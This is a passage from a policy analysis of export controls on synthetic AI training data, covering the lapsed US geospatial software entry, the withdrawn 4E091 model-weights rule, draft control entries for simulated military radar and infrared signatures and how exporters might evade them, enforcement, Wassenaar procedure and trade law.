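The entry covered only software that met every criterion, so it excluded programs without a graphical interface, which an experienced programmer would hardly need. The entry also did little to control synthetic data. A simulation generates labels along with its images, so someone training a model on simulated satellite images doesn't need a tool for picking out objects by hand. The bureau left the corresponding heading for technology, 0E521, empty, so a company could use the controlled software to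 build a labelled dataset and export that dataset without needing a licence under this entry.

0D521 belonged to a temporary series for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but that no other entry covers. These entries last a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend them twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to a multilateral regime. The government proposed the 0D521 control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but because of the pandemic Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

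The last extension ran until 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have required a published decision by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's table of temporary entries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, shows none. The table still includes the geospatial software, but gives 6 January 2023 as the date it would become EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law student's article, still treats the control as current and recommends it as a good example of narrow drafting.

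Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), entry 4E091 required a licence to export a model's weights to any country if training had taken 10²⁶ or more operations, with an exception for many allied destinations. The bureau treated the amount of computing as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability but said better measures might become available. It excluded published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also excluded closed models that were no more capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them.

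Computing used to collect and curate training data did not count towards the threshold, but computing used to generate it sometimes did. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations that model had used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

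This could make a large difference. By the bureau's arithmetic, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, and running a model takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens came from an unpublished teacher model with 500 billion parameters, and that training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating the tokens took about 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 0.2 × 10²⁵. The total is

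(1.2 + 0.2 + 9) × 10²⁵ = 1.04 × 10²⁶,

so the smaller model needs a licence (unless a published model is equally capable) even though its teacher does not.

A developer could have avoided the extra count by publishing the generated data. It is less clear whether taking 9% of the data from each of several teacher models would have worked, because the rule refers to a "single" model in one sentence and "multiple models" in another. The 10% condition also missed the most efficient datasets, because fine-tuning on a dataset as small as s1's takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the base model. The rule required a licence for model weights but not for generated data.

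Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that month that it would withdraw the rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it.

### A draft entry

Control lists have no letter for data, but a drafter could follow the example of 4E091. In that entry, the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed AI model weights as a separate item under E, the letter for technology. Simulated signatures of military platforms could be listed the same way. A signature is the pattern that a vehicle, ship or aircraft produces on a sensor such as a radar or an infrared camera. These datasets should be among the easiest to define because they have an obvious military use and few civilian buyers.

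An entry that used every plausible parameter might cover datasets of simulated radar or infrared signatures having all of the following (the numbers are only illustrations):

- a. Subject: they show ground vehicles, vessels or aircraft on the Munitions List.
- b. Fidelity: they differ from measured signatures of the same platform by no more than 3 decibels on average.
- c. Size: they contain 1,000 or more signatures of any one platform.
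- d. Labelling: they include labels that identify the type of platform.
- e. Provenance: software specially designed for military use generated them.
- f. Performance: a recognition model trained only on them identifies at least 80% of measured signatures correctly.

The subject of the data is the most useful parameter, because an official can usually check it by looking at the data. But to avoid the control, a seller could simulate a civilian aircraft that closely resembles a military one, such as the Boeing 737, on which the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is based. A seller could also change a tank's proportions slightly and call it a generic vehicle. The buyer would lose some accuracy, but perhaps not much if the shapes were close. An entry that covered everything resembling a listed platform would also cover airliners like the 737.

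A fidelity limit is harder to apply. Exporters have to classify their own products, and a company without access to the measured signatures can't tell whether its data is within 3 decibels of them. Data outside the limit may still be good for training, because variety often matters more than realism. A company that knew the measurements could also evade the limit by adding 4 decibels to every radar return and telling the buyer to subtract them, which would take one line of code.

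A size limit is easy to check but also easy to avoid. Camus and colleagues' Salsa dataset had 2,160 images of each vehicle. A seller could split it into three sets of 720 images per vehicle, each below the limit of 1,000, and send one set a month. Drafters could count all transfers to the same buyer together, or lower the limit. The entry would still need a minimum size, or a few pictures in a sales brochure might require a licence.

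A seller can provide labels separately from the images. If a simulator produces its images in a fixed order, the seller can send them unlabelled and explain over the phone that the first 2,160 show a T-72, the next 2,160 a T-62, and so on. The entry would have to cover any information that lets the buyer recover the labels, even if it is only spoken.

Provenance is hard to establish from the files. A seller could write a general radar simulator, document that it was for both civilian and military customers, and so keep it outside the American definition of "specially designed". The seller could also train a generative model on a military simulator's images and sell the new model's output. Because the entry would cover only simulated data, a seller might claim that simulated signatures were real to avoid it. Measured signatures might need a licence under other rules, but an official shouldn't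 have to determine whether signatures are measured or simulated before knowing which rule applies.

The performance of a trained model is closest to what governments care about, and China's draft criteria for AI agents use success rates in a similar way. But a dataset has no single score. Two French teams' results with MOCEM's images differed by about ten points, so similar data could fall on either side of a limit depending on who trained the model. The entry would have to specify a network, a training method and a set of measured test images, and somebody would have to give exporters access to those images or run the test for them.

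A seller who knew the official test could also make the dataset fail it, for instance by adding several thousand wrongly labelled images and giving the buyer a list of the ones to delete. Even a dataset that nobody has tampered with may fail the test and still be valuable. The simulated images in Raeker and colleagues' experiment would have failed an 80% test on their own, but they greatly improved a system that also had a few real images.

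Better training methods would raise the score of an unchanged dataset, so a file that needed no licence one year might need one the next. The bureau anticipated a similar problem with 4E091 and specified that the computing threshold for matching the best published model should not fall as algorithms improved. A performance test for datasets could likewise use a fixed training method, but it would become less realistic as methods improved.

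Each extra parameter in the draft gives sellers another way out, because they only have to miss one. A better version would use fewer:

*Datasets specially designed to train or test a system to recognise ground vehicles, vessels or aircraft on the Munitions List by their radar or infrared signatures, and information for labelling or reproducing such datasets.*

The notes could exempt public data and collections with fewer than 100 signatures of any one platform, counting all transfers to the same buyer. This version applies whether or not the data is synthetic, and it would cover pictures of a Boeing 737 if the company made them to help a missile find the P-8. But it depends on evidence of purpose, such as contracts and emails, and on how each country reads "specially designed". A company that kept few records and described its product as general radar research might well escape it.

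The shorter entry would add less to existing law than it seems to, because simulated infrared views of a combat aircraft for a missile seeker are probably controlled technology already. The entry would mainly settle whether the data was "required", which a seller could otherwise dispute. It would leave out ordinary photographs, such as those in TNO's tank project, because buyers can find many of them on the web.

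### Listing the finished system instead

Kolja Brockmann at SIPRI suggests that states could add specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with parameters that would also make it easier to classify the training data and models behind them. An entry for an AI system could include an accuracy threshold. Most military entries have none, which makes it hard to say whether a dataset is "required".

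Suppose the list covered radar systems that identify at least 85% of listed vehicles in a standard test. In the French results, systems trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6%, those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%. Salsa's images would then look like required technology, because training on them takes a system over the threshold. MOCEM's images alone do not, but they raise the score further when added to Salsa's. Since "required" also covers information responsible for exceeding the threshold, MOCEM's images might qualify when a buyer already has Salsa's.

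This is clearer than the present position, but some difficulties remain. In the bureau's example of the 400 MHz product, an engineer can separate technologies D and E from A, B and C, but in a dataset, thousands of images each contribute a little. An official could find out what a dataset contributed by having someone retrain the system without it. That would take a few hours for a radar recogniser but could be very expensive for a large language model.

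The choice of threshold matters even more for facial recognition, which has a large civilian market. An entry based on accuracy alone would cover phones that recognise their owners. Specifying a function, such as finding one person among a million others without that person's cooperation, would work better. Artificial faces made to train phones would then usually be exempt, although a buyer might use the same faces to train a surveillance system.

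### Splitting, regenerating and moving the control to the generator

A cumulative size limit would catch a seller who splits one dataset into several deliveries, if officials know about the earlier ones. Two companies in different countries could still each sell half without being caught, and they might not know about each other.

Regenerating a dataset is harder to stop. Many simulators make their random choices from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. A buyer who has the same software, 3D models, script and seed can usually reproduce the dataset exactly or very nearly. If the buyer already has the software and models, the seller has to send only the script and seed, which take up a few kilobytes. This is why the shorter draft covers information for reproducing a dataset. A competent buyer may not need an exact copy, since published research can help them make a similar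 dataset. Anyone can learn from the Salsa paper, for example, that simulating rough ground gives better results than simulating flat ground.

A government could control the generator instead, as the United States did in 2020 when it listed software for training networks but not the data. That could work for a specialised simulator that its owner keeps private. It would be pointless for Blender or FLUX, which are already widely available and have many legitimate users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. For military signatures, the best chokepoints are probably accurate models of the platforms and the secret measurements needed to check a simulation. Both are easier to protect than the images, and often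 already need a licence.

Regulators could also restrict access to computing power. The November 2026 rule that withdrew 4E091 also requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This could raise the cost of generating huge amounts of text with a large model. It would not affect someone making radar images with Salsa, which runs on a single gaming graphics card.

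### What investigators could find

Most datasets would leave the country as encrypted internet traffic, which customs officers do not see. Cremean points out that software, unlike a nuclear weapon, cannot be counted and inventoried, and the same is true of data. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

Enforcement therefore depends on what investigators can reconstruct later. Brockmann mentions specialised audits that use digital forensics. An auditor could ask a company for its contracts, access logs and records of file transfers, then check whether anyone abroad had opened the controlled dataset. Investigators who seized a foreign buyer's disk could compare its files with the seller's, usually by using hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Comparing hashes finds exact copies quickly, but changing one pixel produces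 a different hash, so investigators would also need software that recognises near-identical images.

Audits are most useful against companies that already hold licences and keep good records. They are much less likely to find a small firm that never applied for a licence. Even when an audit finds a violation, it is usually too late to get the data back, although the prospect of a large fine may deter other sellers.

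Provenance metadata, a record attached to a file that says who made it, with what software and from which sources, could make audits easier. If the maker signs it cryptographically, an investigator can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. But a company can sign a false record, such as one claiming that a dataset came from public photographs, and anyone who receives the files can save new copies without the record. Missing metadata doesn't prove wrongdoing, because most innocent datasets have none either.

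A watermark is a hidden pattern in the data itself, so it can survive when somebody removes the metadata. It might show that a picture or text came from a particular generator, if the generator's owner added the watermark and keeps the means to detect it. Someone running an openly available generator on their own computer can often turn the watermark off. Cropping, blurring and adding noise, which developers routinely do to training images, may also destroy it.

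Watermarks would probably be most useful as a licence condition. The seller could put a different pattern in each customer's copy. If the dataset later turned up in an embargoed country, the pattern would identify whose copy had leaked, but not whether the customer had sold it or had it stolen. But a buyer can delete the files after training and keep only the model. Experiments on traits hidden in data suggest that some mark might carry over into the weights, but investigators could detect it mainly when they know which base model the buyer used.

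Synthetic images may also contain accidental evidence of their origin. Liiv and colleagues' artificial drones were much more uniform in brightness than real ones, and an investigator could use a difference like that to show that a dataset presented as real measurements came from a simulation. This will get harder as simulators improve, and it wouldn't show where the data was sent.

### How an entry gets onto a list

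In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a participating state proposes the wording, technical experts from the member states negotiate it, and the annual plenary adopts it if nobody objects. Writing it into national law can then be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put decisions from Wassenaar's 2021 plenary into American regulations in February 2023.

Under Wassenaar's published criteria for dual-use items, members consider whether states outside the group can supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. The shorter draft meets the clarity criterion reasonably well but does badly on effective control. Whether it meets the outside-supply criterion depends mainly on China, which is not a member. Members sometimes remove items because outside states can supply them. In 2021 they removed fluorinated silicone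 fluids because countries outside Wassenaar had developed or acquired the expertise to make them over the previous two decades. Expertise in synthetic data could spread much faster than expertise in those fluids did.

A government that expects a veto can impose a control alone. The United States could use the temporary series again and put a dataset under the empty heading 0E521. The Commerce Department would need the Defense and State Departments to agree, but it could impose the control immediately and take comments afterwards, as it did in 2020. For emerging technologies, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also requires officials to consider the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing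 system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The case for such protections is stronger for text datasets, because people can read them.

In the EU, a member state can require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item on grounds of public security or human rights. Other member states can then apply the same requirement to their own exporters. Brockmann also suggests that states publish guidance on when training data counts as "required". States could do this without a new entry or Russia's consent, and the guidance would help exporters who want to comply.

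Small groups of states can also adopt the same control without Wassenaar's approval. The United States did this in September 2024 for certain quantum, semiconductor and metal-printing items, and let exporters send many of them without a licence to countries that had introduced equivalent controls. Cremean considers such agreements generally feasible, but thinks it is harder to stop rivals from copying the technology or finding another supplier. A group that included the United States and France would cover the makers of SAMPLE and MOCEM, but a Chinese laboratory with its own simulator could still sell to anyone Beijing allowed.

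## Should the trade be restricted, monitored or left open?

A government that can write a control for synthetic datasets still has to decide whether it wants one. It could require licences for some sales, ask sellers to register and record what they sell, or leave the trade alone. Five tests help to compare these choices:

- Military significance: how much would the data help a buyer to build or improve weapons?
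- Foreign availability: could the buyer get something similar elsewhere?
- Definition: can officials describe the item clearly enough for exporters to recognise it?
- Detection: can officials find out about transfers?
- Cost: what would the rule cost legitimate users?

The first four follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's (2018) criteria for selecting dual-use items. An item must be a "major or key" element of military capability before members consider the other three criteria. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, argued that international export controls assume governments can identify their targets, control transfers and define the items. Wassenaar's criteria leave out cost, but Bown (2020), an economist, warned that a badly balanced American policy would fail to address security risks, burden the economy and harm trade relations.

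### The case for restriction

Mantellassi wrote that synthetic data could narrow the digital divide by giving more people the means to develop AI, but that it could also spread military AI by "lowering the bar of entry" to advanced models. The French radar experiments support this worry about states that have few radar aircraft or nobody to label their data.

Governments may also have reason to act before a market grows, because they cannot recall datasets that companies have already sold. A licence requirement costs the industry least while there are few sellers and little business to lose. Companies that expect to need licences are also more likely to keep good contracts and access logs from the start.

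UNIDIR has asked for research on restrictions but has not called for them. Khlaaf and colleagues want restrictions on data for several military purposes, and Dagher wants to stop American companies from selling training data to Chinese labs. None of the three proposes a licence for every synthetic dataset.

Acting early also means acting with little evidence about what companies sell, so officials would have to guess which products to name.

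A buyer who can't get a licence may make the data themselves. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. China used its own processors instead, and TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Most datasets would be far cheaper to replace than those processors. Restriction might still delay a buyer, and a delay of a few months could matter in a war.

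Mantellassi points out that companies have most of the ability to generate and test synthetic datasets, and that states with fewer resources depend on these companies for the quality of their data. This gives the sellers' governments some leverage, because a buyer who needs images of each new tank has to keep buying. But a restriction would work best against these poorer states, because a major military power could make its own data.

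### The case for openness

Armed forces often want to share training data but can't, because the recordings are classified. Mantellassi suggests that synthetic datasets could serve as "neutral ground", on which states develop and test AI together without exchanging real military data. For instance, two navies could swap simulated radar images of a third country's ships. Swapping real recordings might show each navy how good the other's radar is. Allies could also train their systems on the same datasets so that the systems work together more easily. Even close partners find this difficult. Deng notes that Australia's defence department has struggled with data standards that differ from those of its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence group.

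Supporters of restriction could reply that governments can exempt allies. Wassenaar's guidance allows general licences, which let exporters send certain items to a group of countries without applying for each sale. But such an exemption would not help states that distrust each other, and they have the most to gain from neutral ground.

Openness also helps states with little data of their own. *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, a United Nations University policy brief, explores how synthetic data could help countries in the Global South use AI for development. Mantellassi reports that a lack of data is a significant barrier to military AI in parts of the world that are still digitalising. Removing this barrier benefits the buyer but poses a proliferation risk to its neighbours. The benefit also depends on the data fitting local conditions, so Mantellassi wants sellers to disclose who made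 a dataset, for what purpose and with what assumptions.

A more uncomfortable argument against restriction is that good data can make military systems less likely to hit the wrong target. Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a recognition system worked badly on pictures taken from directly overhead, possibly because its training pictures were taken from the ground. Simulation can supply the missing angles. An army refused suitable data might use the flawed system anyway. But the same data would also make the weapon more effective against its intended targets, so this argument is weakest for buyers likely to choose unlawful targets.

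Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI objects to broad controls because of the disruption they would cause, though he did not estimate how much. He does not favour an open trade either, and expects stronger export controls to become increasingly important. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) urged the US Commerce Department to exclude AI from export controls because the vast majority of AI's uses would be civilian. That is a good reason not to control street scenes or mathematics problems, but it has little bearing on a dataset of infrared views of a combat aircraft, made for a missile seeker.

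### Does the 2020 advice from Georgetown still hold?

In a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Flynn advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and "datasets without military use". Flynn argued that American AI depended on open sharing, that compliance would burden small companies most, and that researchers would resent limits on what they could publish.

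In the paper, Flynn called "militarily sensitive data sets" useful targets for export control, but thought that existing rules covered them and that governments could meet future needs by extending controls on end uses and end users.

The evidence that existing rules cover such data was weak. Flynn's footnote quotes a comment from the arms manufacturer Raytheon about technical data for certain military electronics, and refers generally to the US Munitions List. The comment does not mention training data. Six years later, Brockmann was more cautious about whether the rules cover such data.

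Flynn also assumed that training data came mostly as "enormous human-labelled datasets" and that each trained system did one narrow job. Under those conditions, a dataset's subject is a fairly good guide to whether it is military. This is still true of tank pictures, but much less true of data for language models. The examples in s1 improved a general model that a hospital or an army could use. Such data has some military use, so it no longer falls clearly on the unrestricted side of Flynn's line. Restricting it would still achieve little while others publish similar data for free. Flynn's advice therefore holds for most language data, although part of the reasoning is out of date.

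American policy has changed more than the advice has. Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips until the government had tightened controls on the machines that make them. Washington has since restricted advanced chips, and in 2025 it issued restrictions on model weights, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls "first-of-its-kind", and later withdrew them. But in January 2026 the government reopened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as Congress was becoming more interested in limiting remote access to advanced computing, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. US export control lists still have no entry for training datasets.

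### What monitoring would reveal

Monitoring would let most sales go ahead while giving officials more information about them. It could take several forms, with quite different costs.

**Registration before export** would show who sells what to whom. A form for datasets, similar to China's temporary one for listed technologies, could replace guesses about the size of the trade and would reveal whether companies sell simulated military images. Each form might take only an hour or two to complete, but a rule that covered every download would produce an enormous number of them. Applying the rule only above a minimum price, or exempting public data, would keep the number manageable. Sellers would also worry that anyone who obtained the register could see competitors' training plans.

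**Record-keeping** is less work for sellers, since they don't have to send anything until officials ask. Wassenaar's guidance for general licences says exporters should keep a description of the goods, the date, the quantity, and the names and addresses of the recipient or end user. For a dataset, "quantity" would have to mean something like the number of records, and the seller could keep a hash of the files to show what it had sent. These sales records would help investigators trace a leak, but officials would get no warning before a sale.

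**Customer checks** could help sellers spot suspicious orders. Wassenaar publishes 35 questions for this purpose. Several suit datasets well, including whether a customer who claims a civilian use is connected to the military, and whether the customer has asked for unusual changes to a standard product. A driving-simulation company should ask questions if a customer wants tanks added to its street scenes. Questions about packaging, spare parts or a refusal of routine installation suit machine tools better than downloads. These checks are practical for a company with a few large customers, but a small seller could easily miss a front company and might turn away honest buyers from countries it knows little about.

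Brockmann recommends **guidance on "required" technology**. Exporters would learn from it how officials interpret the law, though officials would learn nothing about individual sales. A government could publish worked examples for datasets, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does with its 400 MHz product, and say whether simulated data that raises a recogniser's accuracy by a few points counts as required. Officials would have to write the examples and revise them as training methods improve, but exporters would spend less on legal advice. Mantellassi reports a view that rigid guidelines on synthetic data could be premature in the military domain because good practice is not yet established. That objection is stronger against quality standards than against an explanation of existing law.

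Companies could also attach information about a dataset's origin to the dataset itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) urged business leaders to build traceability and provenance systems for synthetic data. Mantellassi mentions Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. A format like this would make registration and record-keeping cheaper.

All these measures depend on sellers who cooperate. Officials also couldn't expect much from inspections after a sale. Wassenaar's guidance says that such checks are voluntary for the recipient and that their only benefit is to inform future licensing decisions. An inspector who visits a factory can at least see whether a machine is still there, but finding a dataset on a buyer's computer doesn't show how many copies exist or what models the buyer has trained.

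### Wider military end-use controls

Brockmann suggests a middle course between adding a new entry to control lists and monitoring alone. States could expand their controls on military end uses to cover certain high-risk destinations and users, including those likely to divert AI models or use them in grave violations of human rights or the laws of war.

Wassenaar's members agreed in 2003 on a catch-all control for military end uses, but like the EU's, it covers only destinations under an arms embargo. Under Brockmann's proposal, a similar requirement could apply to an army that is not under an embargo but has a record of attacking civilians. If that army tried to buy a dataset like TNO's tank pictures for a drone, the exporting country's government could stop the sale, while a university in the same country as the army could still buy it.

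States could do this without renegotiating the 2003 agreement, which allows each of them to restrict exports for other public policy reasons and to define "military end use" for itself. Its suggested definition is use "in conjunction with" an item on the national military list. Training a missile seeker fits this definition more easily than the EU's narrower one. A government could remove the remaining doubt by adding the training of AI models to its own definition.

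Flynn also preferred end-use controls to new restrictions on general data. Aitel, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagreed with the general approach, arguing that good export controls contain numbers, such as a chip's feature size in nanometres, so that industry knows exactly what it may sell. He criticised the American rule on geospatial imagery software because it had no such numbers, and because the same code might escape the rule if a company used it for medical images. His argument works well for chips, but datasets have no equally reliable number, as the illustrative limits on fidelity, size and performance showed. A rule about a dataset's use may therefore be clearer than one about its contents.

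A wider catch-all control, like the existing ones, would work only if someone knew about the buyer's plans. Naming destinations would also cause diplomatic trouble, especially with governments that consider themselves partners. Some companies might then stop selling to anyone in those countries, including the civilian customers the rule was meant to spare.

### What trade law allows

A licence requirement for datasets could conflict with the free-flow-of-data clauses in several digital trade agreements. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, requires members to let businesses transfer information electronically across borders. Members may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective, but only if the restriction isn't arbitrary, discriminatory or broader than necessary. They have more freedom under the agreement's security exception, which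 allows measures that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has similar provisions. RCEP, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, Japan and Australia, also bars members from disputing each other's security measures under its data-flow clause. The United States and China have no free trade agreement with each other, so such a clause would not protect American sales of training data to Chinese labs.

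World Trade Organization (WTO) law is less clear. GATT, its agreement on goods, generally prohibits export restrictions, including those imposed through licences. But WTO members have never settled whether a file sent over the internet is a good or a service, and the agreement on services contains much less about restrictions on what a country's own companies sell abroad.

Both agreements have security exceptions that allow a government to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, to supplies for a military establishment, or to a war or other emergency in international relations. They also allow action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, which should cover controls that Resolution 1540 requires. A licence requirement for missile-seeker data sold to a foreign army easily fits these exceptions. A ban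 on selling mathematics problems to civilian AI labs would probably have to be justified by an emergency in international relations.

In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia decided that when a country cites an emergency to justify trade restrictions, panels can review whether the emergency exists. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself. Enforcement is doubtful either way, because the WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

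The WTO moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions is a separate matter because it concerned taxes, not licences. Members first adopted it in 1998 and usually renewed it about every two years, according to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). It was a political commitment that nobody could enforce through WTO dispute settlement. It expired in March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US government blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. The two countries had favoured a two-year extension, according to Jose. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the moratorium had still not been restored when the WTO's General Council ended a later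 meeting without decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Many countries still promise not to charge these duties. Sixty-seven WTO members have adopted an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bars the duties among its parties, and a coalition of 23 made a similar pledge from 8 May 2026. The legal status of the larger agreement is disputed. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) quotes the United States as insisting that it is not a WTO agreement. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the lapse to have little immediate effect, partly because many other agreements also prohibit the duties.

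The lapse removes one obstacle for countries that want to tax imports of training data. A duty would make foreign data more expensive, but the exporter's government could not use it to stop a dangerous sale. The duty might produce useful information as a side effect, since importers would have to declare what they bought and how much they paid.

### Applying the five tests

| Test | Licence for every synthetic dataset | Licence for military signatures only | Wider military end-use controls | Registration and records | No new rule |
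|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military significance | Low for most of the data | High | High, if officials identify the right buyers | Unclear until sellers report | Existing controls still cover some dangerous sales |
| Foreign availability | High, and often free | Varies by vehicle or aircraft | Varies; other countries may still sell | Matters little, because sales go ahead | Buyers can use any supplier |
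| Ability to define the item | Poor, because experts disagree about "synthetic" | Fair, using subject and purpose | Fair, because the rule describes the use | Fair, with a minimum price | Not needed |
| Ability to detect transfers | Poor | Poor | Poor without intelligence | Good only for honest sellers | No new information |
| Cost to legitimate users | Very high | Low | Low to moderate | Low for each sale | None |

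Requiring a licence for every synthetic dataset does badly on all five tests. It also would not cover real recordings that can train the same systems. That gap is hard to justify, because Deng found that synthetic data mostly makes existing risks more widespread rather than creating new ones.

The other options differ more in the consequences of a missed violation than in what officials could detect. A seller who evades registration leaves the government with an incomplete record of the trade, while one who evades a licence requirement may supply data to a hostile army as honest companies continue to pay for compliance. Penalties can deter only those sellers whom investigators have a reasonable chance of catching.

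Foreign availability varies by dataset. A buyer can find plenty of photographs and 3D models of a T-72 tank, so refusing a licence for simulated images of one would achieve little. Accurate infrared signatures of a new stealth aircraft might be available from only one or two companies, so a licence requirement could keep the data from a buyer for years.

A government could use registration to learn which of these cases is more common before deciding whether to license anything. The drawback is that if officials collected information for two years and then found a dangerous trade in aircraft signatures, they could restrict new sales, but buyers would keep what they already had.
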